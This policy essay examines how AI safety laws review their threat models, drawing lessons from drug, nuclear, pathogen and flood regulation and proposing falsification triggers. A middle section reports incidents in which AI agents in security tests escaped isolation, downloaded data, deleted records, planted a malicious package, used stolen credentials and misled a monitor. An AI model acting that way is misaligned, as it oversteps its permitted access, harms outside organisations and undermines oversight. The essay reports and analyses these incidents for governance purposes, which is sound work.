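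The panel has already influenced enforcement without an alert. After a special meeting in October about incidents in which companies lost control of their models, it contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office already knew about those incidents and could request information on its own authority. An alert would be more useful for a danger that the AI Office had overlooked or did not want to pursue, but those are also the cases where it matters most that the AI Office can close an alert without explanation.

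### The EU early warning system for new drugs

The EU has a more developed system for new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that the United Nations drug conventions do not cover but that may pose similar dangers. Producers can slightly alter a banned drug to make a legal one, so regulators have to keep finding and assessing new substances.

Police, customs officers, forensic laboratories and hospitals come across unfamiliar substances, and national offices report them to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA). The early warning system formally notified 50 new substances in 2025, according to EUDA. The agency was already monitoring about 1,000, according to EU Reporter. If a substance seems to threaten health or society across the EU, a series of steps can follow, with deadlines set by a 2017 EU reform.

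| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report on the substance | The drugs agency | 5 weeks |
| Request for a risk assessment | The Commission | 2 weeks |
| Risk assessment | The agency's scientific committee | 6 weeks |
| Decision on an EU-wide ban | The Commission | No undue delay; if it decides within 6 weeks not to act, it must explain why to Parliament and the Council |
| Objection to the delegated act | Parliament or the Council | 2 months, with a possible 2-month extension |
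| Change to national law | Member states | 6 months |

About 13 months would pass between the start of the initial report and the deadline for national bans if each body used all its allotted time, nobody extended the objection period and the Commission adopted its act six weeks after the risk assessment. National governments can ban a substance sooner under their own laws.

EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026) describes a recent use of the procedure to control 2-MMC, 4-BMC and NEP, stimulants sold and used as legal replacements for drugs such as MDMA, amphetamine and cocaine. Member states had reported more poisonings and wider availability through the early warning system. The risk assessments then covered health and social harm, use in Europe, international trafficking and the role of organised crime. Neither Parliament nor the Council blocked the Commission's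 delegated directive, which entered into force on 12 January 2026. The agency had still not put the risk assessments on its website at the end of that month, so the public could not read the evidence when the directive took effect.

The agency issues notifications for far more substances in a year than the Commission bans. Most notifications lead only to monitoring, so a false alarm does little harm. The EU bans a substance only after a detailed assessment, so stronger consequences require stronger evidence.

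However, the system mostly detects drugs that people are already selling, and some users have been poisoned by the time it acts. Producers can also respond to each ban by switching to another substance. 2-MMC, for instance, is a close chemical relative of 3-MMC, which the EU banned in 2022. A newer measure addresses this problem earlier in the supply chain. EUDA (2026) reports that the Commission has introduced controls on nine chemicals used to make illegal drugs, following the agency's 2025 assessments. The agency has also begun to publish threat assessments, starting with a pilot on highly potent synthetic opioids in the Baltic region.

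### What AI regulators lack

Drug regulators can detect a new substance without its maker's cooperation, because a laboratory can identify it from a seized packet. AI regulators, by contrast, rely heavily on developers for information about training compute, internal test results and incidents. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and test them. A model that a company uses only internally is much harder to detect, and its danger may be apparent only to the people who built it.

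A drug is also easier to identify than a dangerous model. Laboratories in different countries can confirm that they have found the same molecule, and its structure does not change after the EU bans it. But a company can fine-tune a model, connect it to new tools or run many copies together, and each change may make it more dangerous. An AI regulator would therefore have to decide how much a model could change before it needed a new assessment.

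Drug regulators can roughly measure harm by counting poisonings and deaths. AI also causes measurable harm, but the catastrophes that laws on advanced AI aim to prevent may not begin with a gradual rise in smaller accidents. Officials may have to act on evidence about what a model could do. The AI Act allows for this by letting the scientific panel issue an alert on suspicion. The AI Office then has two weeks to respond, the same time the Commission has to request a risk assessment of a new drug.

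Those differences are hard to remove, but the Commission's duty to give reasons would be easy to copy. When the Commission decides not to ban a drug after a risk assessment, it must explain why to Parliament and the Council. It could amend its own implementing regulation so that the AI Office must tell the scientific panel why it closed an alert, with confidential details left out of any public version. This would take up time in an already small evaluation unit, but the AI Office is unlikely to receive many alerts because each needs the support of 31 experts.

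Even with this change, the procedure would mainly help the Commission find dangerous models below the threshold. The drug system is similar in that the Commission adds substances to a list without reconsidering why the list exists. If the panel sent ten justified alerts about models far below 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office could deal with each one on time and still have no duty to ask whether training compute was the right measure.

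## Required reviews of threat models

Required reviews take place at set intervals, whether or not anyone has alerted the AI Office. Developers must do most of the reviews in AI law, to keep their own threat models current. The European Commission must also review two of the AI Act's lists every year. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems in ways their developers had not anticipated in testing. These incidents gave an early indication of how much reviewers can catch.

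### A threat model written out in full

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to writing scenarios for each systemic risk and modelling how it could lead to harm. The chapter calls this "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.

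Suppose a developer wants to know whether criminals could use its new model to black out a region. Its threat model might look like this.

| Part | Assumption | Evidence that the assumption is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million | Two amateurs manage a similar attack |
| Route | They pay for access to the model and use it to break into a power company's control systems | They download an open-weight model instead |
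| Capability needed | The model can find unknown software flaws and run a long attack with little help | A newer model does much better in realistic tests |
| Safeguard | The developer's filters stop most harmful requests | Users share a reliable way around the filters |
| Harm | 200,000 homes lose power for three days | The same control systems turn out to run hospitals and waterworks |

The actor in this example comes from the Code, which uses almost the same profile to describe outsiders who might try to steal a model.

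Separating the parts lets a reviewer see how much each one matters. Suppose ten such groups try every year, 30% get past the filters, the model is good enough for 20% of those, and half of the remaining attacks cause a blackout. The expected number of blackouts is 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. If a better model raises the 20% to 60%, the figure triples to 0.9. If criminals can instead download an equally capable open-weight model with no filters, the 30% becomes 100% and the figure rises to 1. If both happen, it reaches 3. A developer that retested its own model every month but never reconsidered which route criminals might use would miss the effect of the open-weight model.

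Real developers rarely have figures this neat. The Code therefore also accepts rough ratings, such as an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact.

### What developers must review, and when

Under the Code, a developer must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, drawing on past incidents, forecasts, and information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

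The developer then maintains a framework, which sets out its general method for managing risk, and a Model Report, which covers a particular model and justifies its release. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. In the blackout example, the developer might write that its reasoning depends on the filters stopping at least 70% of attackers. If tests later showed that they stopped only 40%, it would have to update the report.

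California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less detail. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under the California law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the framework must cover the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical.

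| Document | Regular review | What prompts an earlier one | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework | Every 12 months | Good reason to think it inadequate, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a major change in a model | The AI Office, within five business days of an update |
| EU Model Report | Every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Anything that seriously undermines the case for release | The AI Office, within five business days of an update |
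| California and New York frameworks | At least once a year | Criteria the developer chooses | The public, within 30 days of a material change |
| California and New York summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, unless another schedule applies | No set event | A state office, in confidence |

The Code can require a developer to carry out a new framework assessment after a near miss, even if the near miss involved another company's similar model. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not.

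Rules that apply only when a company releases a model don't cover the damage it can do while the company is still testing it or using it for research. The quarterly summaries address this gap. But California lets the developer set a different "reasonable" schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in New York the state office must agree to any other schedule.

### Who checks whether a review was any good

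The AI Office receives the European documents, usually without redactions, and can question the developer or evaluate the model itself. With about 40 people in its safety unit and probably more than 50 models above the compute threshold, it cannot examine every update closely. The Code therefore relies heavily on checks inside the company. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, and somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, must tell the board whether the process is adequate. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study the European Commission published in October 2026, found that this division of responsibilities needed more clarification than the rest of the Code's commitment on managing risk, and provided a checklist for it.

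Developers must normally also bring in independent evaluators or explain why they did not. These evaluators are good at finding out whether a model can do something dangerous, but they are less likely to discover that the developer has focused on the wrong danger unless their contract lets them examine the threat model too.

California has no equivalent of the AI Office's supervision. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries, but SB 53 does not require it to judge their quality. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework or misrepresents its compliance. A shallow review is harder to punish, because the developer only has to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework. Since the developer publishes a justification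 only when it makes a material change, outsiders cannot distinguish a careful review that found nothing wrong from a cursory one.

Employees may be the best check on these reviews. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. The RAISE Act has no such protection, according to Morrison Foerster, but its penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations. New York's new office can also write rules, so it could require developers to file a short account of each yearly review, even if they changed nothing. That would take little work and make it easier to spot a developer that had stopped reviewing its threat models.

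### The Commission's first yearly assessment

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the prohibitions in Article 5 need amendment. The Commission sends its findings to Parliament and the Council, which have no duty to respond. The review does not cover the compute threshold because it is on neither list.

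The European Commission submitted its first findings on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) drew on meetings with member states, 547 responses to a public consultation in summer 2025, and a database of AI incidents that the OECD compiles mostly from media coverage. The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission studied about 30% (roughly 1,100) in more detail to see whether the existing lists covered them.

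The review concluded that the prohibitions did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. This was a real gap, and the European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), closed it by banning such systems. The review probably contributed little to the ban. The amendment is dated 8 July, seven weeks after the Commission submitted its report, and Parliament and the Council were already negotiating it when the report came out.

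The Commission proposed no changes to Annex III. About a fifth of respondents to the consultation had suggested additions, including home and car insurance, tenant screening and debt collection. The Commission marked these for further monitoring. It did the same for AI companions and mental-health chatbots, although it acknowledged that most of them fit none of the listed uses. Adding them might require a new area heading, and the Commission does not have to review the headings until August 2028.

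Member states mostly advised waiting, because the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply and nobody had experience of enforcing them. That is a sensible reason not to remove anything from the list, but a less convincing reason not to add to it, since an unfair insurance decision can harm people whether or not the Act's other rules are in force. The Commission had a better reason to wait, because the database contained brief summaries, often without enough detail to classify an incident.

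The incident data also weakened the review. They were almost a year old when the Commission submitted its report, and they came from a database of news stories, which cannot include failures that companies have not disclosed. One member state had suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to create malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought that other EU laws already covered this risk, but marked the risk for monitoring. The second assessment is due in 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

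### AI agents that broke into real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nine days later Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth case, which had happened in January.

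Anthropic's incidents all happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment left them connected. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks.

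The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped once it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

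Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case, so better isolation alone would not solve the problem.

None of these events fits the blackout example above. No criminal was involved, the events came about through the developer's own safety testing, and someone had deliberately turned off the main safeguard. A developer using a threat model built around malicious users would have missed them, however often it reviewed the model.

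### Would the incidents count under the law?

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and most of the definition depends on death or injury. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is wider and covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

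| Ground for reporting | Do Anthropic's four incidents meet it? |
|---|---|
| California and New York: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury | No |
| California and New York: harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No sign of harm on this scale |
| California and New York: loss of control that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
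| California and New York: a model deceives its developer to escape control, and this materially increases catastrophic risk | Probably not |
| AI Act: breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property | Possibly, for the downloaded data and deleted records |
| EU Code: a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | Probably |

Of the American grounds, deception is the closest call. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. However, when it later tested one of its monitoring tools on the Mythos 5 case, the model's written reasoning led the tool to conclude that everything was a simulation. Analysis of the model's internal workings also weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Even if a court called this deception, the Attorney General would have to show that it materially increased the risk of a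 catastrophe.

In the EU, the answer could depend on where the victims were and whether the model was on the European market. The internal research model was not for sale anywhere. If the Code's ground applies, the developer has five days to report after learning of its model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

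Each of these deadlines starts when the developer learns of the event, so they work only if developers look for such events. Anthropic's original search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. A less thorough company could have missed all four cases without breaking any deadline.

Outsiders cannot tell whether either company reported anything to California, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly anonymised summaries from January 2027. If the companies decided their incidents did not meet the definition, the summaries may omit the year's best-known failures of control.

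One reason to keep the definition narrow is that agents make many small mistakes, and an office that received reports of them all would have trouble finding the important ones. But a legislature could add one specific ground that doesn't require injury, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Four cases in 481 million transcripts would not overwhelm the office. The addition would also give regulators warning of a dangerous tendency before it caused the kind of harm the laws exist to prevent.

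### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within two months. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It had seen milder forms of both tendencies before, so it did not consider them new kinds of failure, but it now thought their consequences could be more severe.

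The company added tests for these situations, including an exercise that a model can solve only by going outside its permitted targets. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that they thought the environment was simulated, which it was, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic also introduced stricter monitoring and new requirements for contractors, and gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate.

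An unexpected event, not a scheduled review, prompted these substantial revisions. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not anticipated the incidents and that other gaps probably remain. Some of its new tests draw on incidents at other companies, including an attack by OpenAI's models that involved the AI company Hugging Face. Disclosure by one developer therefore helped another improve its threat model, which is close to the purpose of the Code's rule on near misses.

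Regulators have changed less. The AI Office questioned both companies, and the scientific panel is deciding how to approach loss of control. The EU had less need to add new categories because the Code already covered loss of control and cyberattacks. California's law also already addressed internal use and models that evade control. Both regimes covered roughly the right dangers, but California's reporting threshold was too high to capture the early cases.

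### How nuclear regulators define the threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes one threat model for the whole nuclear power industry. This "design basis threat" specifies the attackers that every plant must be able to repel, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. Inspectors then send a team to stage mock attacks. Congress requires these exercises at each plant at least every three years (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

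The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that NRC staff reviewed the terrorist threat twice a year, but that the NRC had revised this threat model only twice since the late 1970s. The NRC added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, one of them the World Trade Center bombing. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and the size of the vehicle bomb. Attacks prompted both revisions, although the frequent reviews may have kept staff well informed.

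The 2003 revision led plants to install barriers and detection equipment and hire more guards. The industry put its security spending since September 11 at more than $1.2 billion, and that cost gave companies a strong reason to argue about what the threat model should contain.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff showed a draft threat model to the nuclear industry, which objected to including certain weapons because defending against them would be too expensive or was the government's responsibility. The staff then removed some of those weapons. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had made the changes after further analysis of intelligence. GAO did not establish that the industry had caused the changes, but it found that the process made it look as if the NRC had considered what companies could afford instead of what terrorists could do. The NRC's commissioners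 later removed two more weapons that staff considered plausible, without explicit criteria for what a private security force could reasonably be expected to face.

A regulator may legitimately decide that some threats are too great for a company to handle alone. GAO objected that the NRC had mixed this decision with the factual question of how dangerous the attackers were. It recommended that the NRC have an office other than the threat analysts' own collect the industry's comments, and it recorded that the agency had moved this task to other branches. Congress also required the agency to consider 12 factors, including attackers with detailed knowledge of a plant, according to Congressional Research Service (2008). The resulting 2007 rule added cyberattacks and bombs carried by boat.

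The same weakness is worse in AI law, because the developer writes the threat model, decides which safeguards are affordable and reviews its own conclusions. The AI Office could reduce the problem by publishing a few standard threats for every developer to test against, such as the ten-person hacking group in the Code. This would also make results easier to compare. But developers relying on a shared list could all miss the same threats, so they would still need to look for others themselves.

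### The two-yearly review of dangerous pathogens

American laboratories need federal approval to hold certain dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, known as select agents. A 2002 law requires the Department of Health and Human Services to review and republish its list of these agents at least every two years. The department must consider how severely each agent affects health, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines work against it. The Department of Agriculture does the same for threats to animals and plants.

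These reviews have led to both additions to the list and removals from it. In 2012 the health department added the virus that causes SARS and dropped several agents, including the fungus that causes valley fever. It also placed the agents most suited to deliberate misuse, such as anthrax and Ebola, in a new top tier with stricter security. That tier came from a 2010 presidential order, so not all of the 2012 changes came from the routine review.

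The departments have found the interval hard to keep. A review that began in 2020 led to final rules only at the end of 2024, when they removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, from the list. When officials became concerned in 2021 about laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, they added the hybrids through an emergency rule without waiting for the review to finish.

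The duty to republish the list would still be useful in AI law. Even a department that wants no changes must reissue the list and defend it to scientists who think an entry is obsolete or missing. A developer in California, however, can leave its framework unchanged for years without publicly explaining why it still thinks the threats are the same.

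## Stating in advance what would refute a regime's theory of risk

Officials can be required to review a rule without having agreed on what evidence would show that it is wrong. When the European Commission reviewed the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in May 2026, it had no agreed test that the list could fail, so it could finish the review without examining the theory behind the list. A falsification trigger sets such a test in advance.

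### The six parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has a claim, an observation that would contradict it, a bound, someone responsible for measuring, a period and a consequence. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, for example, rests on the theory that its eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement, cover the great majority of the serious harm that AI systems cause in use. A trigger for that theory might look like the following, in which the figures are invented.

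| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The eight areas cover the great majority of serious harm | Critics and defenders argue about different theories |
| Observation | Verified cases of serious harm in other areas, such as AI companions | Officials can dismiss any bad news as irrelevant |
| Bound | More than 30% of all verified cases | Defenders can call any share small |
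| Measurer | An agency outside the Commission | Nobody collects the data, or the Commission marks its own work |
| Period | Two calendar years in a row, with at least 100 cases in each | One odd year sets the trigger off, or officials wait indefinitely for more data |
| Consequence | Within six months, the Commission must propose a new basis for the list or explain to Parliament and the Council why it is keeping the old one | The agency publishes its figures and nothing happens |

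Suppose the agency counts 120 cases in 2028, 42 of them outside the listed areas, and 130 cases in 2029, 45 of them outside. Both shares are about 35%, so the trigger fires. The Commission could reply that 65% of the harm still fell within the list if the law had set no bound, and it would not need to reply at all if the law had set no consequence.

The minimum of 100 cases guards against random variation. If the true share outside the list were only 20%, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing more than 30% in a year with 20 cases, but less than a 1% chance in a year with 100.

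The consequence in this example is a duty to respond, and the list stays in force in the meantime. A sunset clause instead ends a rule on a set date, whatever the evidence shows.

### Popper and the Army planners

The idea of naming a refutation in advance comes from the philosophy of science. In *Science*, a lecture about his early work, Karl Popper (1957) recalled how in 1919 he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight, so stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no shift would have refuted the theory. Adler's theory could explain opposite acts, so neither would refute it. If a man drowned a child, Adler could say that he felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime. If another man risked his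 life to save the child, Adler could say that he also felt inferior and needed to prove his courage.

Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain outcomes, and that confirmations count only when the prediction could have failed. A regulator's theory of risk can fail this test, as Popper thought Adler's psychology did, by explaining every outcome. If a hiring system on the AI Act's list discriminates, the regulator can conclude that the legislature was right to list it. If it doesn't discriminate, the regulator can credit the Act's duties. If an unlisted system harms people, the Commission can add it to the list where the Act allows, without counting the harm as evidence against the theory.

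Military planners came to a similar method for practical reasons. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a technique that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, whose long-range plans had relied on extrapolating trends. Planners first list the assumptions beneath an existing plan and pick out those whose failure would significantly change it, which Dewar later called "load-bearing" assumptions. They then work out which of these could fail within the period of the plan. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, events or thresholds that clearly indicate it is becoming more or less likely to fail. They also choose some actions to protect the assumption and others to prepare for its failure.

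Clear signposts proved hard to find for political assumptions. The Army, for example, assumed that it would continue to play a primary role in keeping the world stable. The United Nations might take over that role, but Dewar and colleagues thought that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would be ambiguous evidence of this. They left it to judgment which events, taken together, would be enough. A falsification trigger requires people to make that judgment before they know whose side the evidence will favour.

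Signposts for technology were easier, because a new weapon has to be demonstrated before an army can field it. The best signposts also come early. The oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Sea that would pay off only if gas prices held up. Prices could collapse if European countries dropped an informal agreement limiting the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets to 35%. To get early warning of this, Shell's planners looked for Soviet politicians and economists who might open up the economy, and identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of them. This account comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's planning, and such books are more likely to include successful forecasts than failed ones.

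Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to prefer signposts that an opponent cannot easily fake, and to assign each one to whoever can best monitor it. Both points apply to AI, where developers hold much of the evidence and may have a stake in what it shows.

### Setting and monitoring triggers on the Thames

Water engineers have taken the method furthest. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines signposts with maps of the options that remain open as conditions change. When a signpost passes a critical value, called a trigger, planners take an action they have already specified. Possible responses include corrective action, which adjusts the plan, and reassessment, for cases where the assumptions critical to the plan's success "have clearly lost validity". In AI law, the equivalents are recalibration and theory revision.

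Haasnoot and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified case from the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands. London uses it in practice. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes to keep tidal surges out of the city. As sea levels rise, it has to close more often, which leaves engineers less time to maintain it. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* gives the limit as an average of 50 closures a year. The long-term flood plan for the estuary uses this figure as a threshold, alongside limits on extreme water levels (Climate London, *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds*, 2021). Contractors must finish improvements before conditions reach a threshold, so the Environment Agency, which runs the plan, has to act on projections instead of waiting until a limit is exceeded.

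The Environment Agency checks ten indicators for its Thames Estuary plan every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) summarises the first check, from 2016. The sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan projected but within its bounds. The Thames Barrier had closed unusually often in the wet winter of 2013–14, but the agency decided that one winter was too little to establish a trend, and it made no changes.

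The next review did change the plan. In 2021 and 2022, Brand and Haigh helped build a model that simulates future closures and accounts for tidal cycles and storm surges as well as sea level. Its results led the agency to bring forward the deadline for raising London's defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency also moved the deadline for choosing a long-term replacement or upgrade for the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

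The closure threshold has all six parts of a trigger, and monitoring it led to a costly decision decades ahead. But the decision only changed the date of work already in the plan, which is closer to recalibration than to theory revision. Some of the other indicators are meant to show whether the estuary is changing in a way its planners did not foresee, which would require the agency to reconsider the type of defences and not just their timing. None had shown such a change by 2016, but some failures would have been hard to notice because the agency had no measurements of waves, no accurate figure for the area of mudflat and saltmarsh, and no results on whether local planning was meeting the plan's objectives. The Thames therefore provides good evidence that a public body can set numerical triggers and act on them, but little evidence about what happens when a theory fails.

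### How if-then commitments differ

AI developers also state conditions in advance, but they use them to decide when safeguards are required. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. In his main example, the "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model had this ability could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to succeed in stealing it.

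The commitment rests on the theory that a shortage of expert advice stops many people from making weapons. If a model becomes a good adviser, the developer adds safeguards, and nobody has to check whether lack of advice was the real obstacle. Karnofsky describes an experiment that could help test the theory. Researchers would give one group of novices a human expert to consult by chat, give another group no expert, and compare how well they do. The main purpose would be to learn which steps are hardest, so that researchers could design quicker tests for AI models, but Karnofsky notes that the results might also indicate whether the basic theory of the risk is sound.

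Suppose the novices carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the difficult steps. Three possible results show how the two tools differ.

| Result | If-then commitment | Falsification trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives much worse advice than an expert | Does not fire | Does not fire, because the theory has not been tested |
| A model advises as well as an expert | Fires, and the developer adds safeguards | Does not fire |
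| Novices with a human expert do no better than novices without one | Does not fire | Fires, and officials reconsider whether advice is the obstacle |

One such experiment would not be conclusive, because the harmless tasks might be too easy or might omit the step where advice helps most. A trigger could therefore require two studies with different tasks. But a regime with only if-then commitments could keep adding safeguards against harmful advice while the main danger came from elsewhere, such as easier access to equipment.

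The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks work like Karnofsky's tripwire. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes one with an unusually precise bound. It applies, among other cases, if AI progress reaches double the fastest rate that the company has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and if automated research is a plausible cause. If the normal rate were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the threshold would be about 81-fold a year. But this is still a condition for the predicted danger arriving, and it does not specify what the company would conclude if AI took over most of its research and progress did not speed up.

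### What happened to Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's policy also shows that a commitment tied to a trigger can be dropped. The first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

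Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including competition between developers and a political climate hostile to regulation. It had also found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also produced ambiguous results. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

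A falsification trigger could fail for the same reasons. Its drafters need a bound that existing instruments can measure and a period short enough for the result to matter. They could also decide in advance how to treat an unclear result, for example by requiring a larger study within a year and treating a second unclear result as a failure of the theory.

Anthropic's announcement also describes something close to the refutation of a theory. The company had hoped that its thresholds would help create agreement about AI risks across the industry and among governments, but it judged that this had mostly not happened and changed the policy. The assessment was candid, but the company chose the timing, the standard and the verdict after the event. If it had committed in 2023 to reconsider unless a government had acted on its evidence by 2025, outsiders could have held it to that.

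Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky supported the new policy and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. The case against specific commitments is strongest when keeping one would make a company fall behind its competitors, as with a pause. It is weaker against a trigger that requires a public authority to explain itself, because no company falls behind while the authority writes its explanation.

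### Rescuing a theory by changing a side assumption

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a prediction never tests a theory on its own, because it also depends on side assumptions, such as that the instruments work. When the prediction fails, a defender can blame one of those assumptions and keep the theory. Popper accepted that such a rescue "is always possible", although he thought it lowered the theory's scientific standing. In the high-risk list example, the Commission could say that the true share of serious harm outside the eight areas is only 15%, and that it appears to be 35% because journalists prefer stories about chatbots.

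The philosopher Imre Lakatos replied that some repairs are better than others. A good repair makes new predictions, and at least some of them turn out to be right. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory required. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that the gravity of an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. Later astronomers tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory eventually accounted for the orbit.

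Drafters can write this standard into a trigger's consequence. If the Commission blames the journalists, it must also predict what a source they do not influence will show. It might predict that hospital and insurance records will put the share outside the list below 20%, and set a date for checking. If those records also show 35%, the excuse has failed and the Commission must propose a new basis for the list. Allowing only one such excuse would prevent the Commission from producing a new one every year.

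When a regime's theory of risk fails its test, there may be no better theory to adopt. Popper recognised that scientists keep a theory despite failed predictions when they have no better one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Legislators can reasonably do the same, since repealing a flawed rule may be worse than keeping it. The trigger would still make them admit that the theory they rely on has failed, and that failure is a good reason to fund research into alternatives.

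### Learning from years without a catastrophe

A few years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence for or against the theory of risk behind a law meant to prevent catastrophes. Suppose officials consider two theories equally likely, one in which advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another in which the chance is 0.1%. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 0.95^5, or 77%, under the first theory and 0.999^5, or 99.5%, under the second. After five such years, the probability of the first theory would therefore fall from 50% to 0.774 / (0.774 + 0.995), or 44%. It would take about 59 years without a catastrophe to bring it down to 5%.

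Safeguards make this harder. If they prevent nine in ten catastrophes, the yearly chances under the two theories fall to 0.5% and 0.01%, and officials would need about 600 years without a catastrophe to reach the same conclusion.

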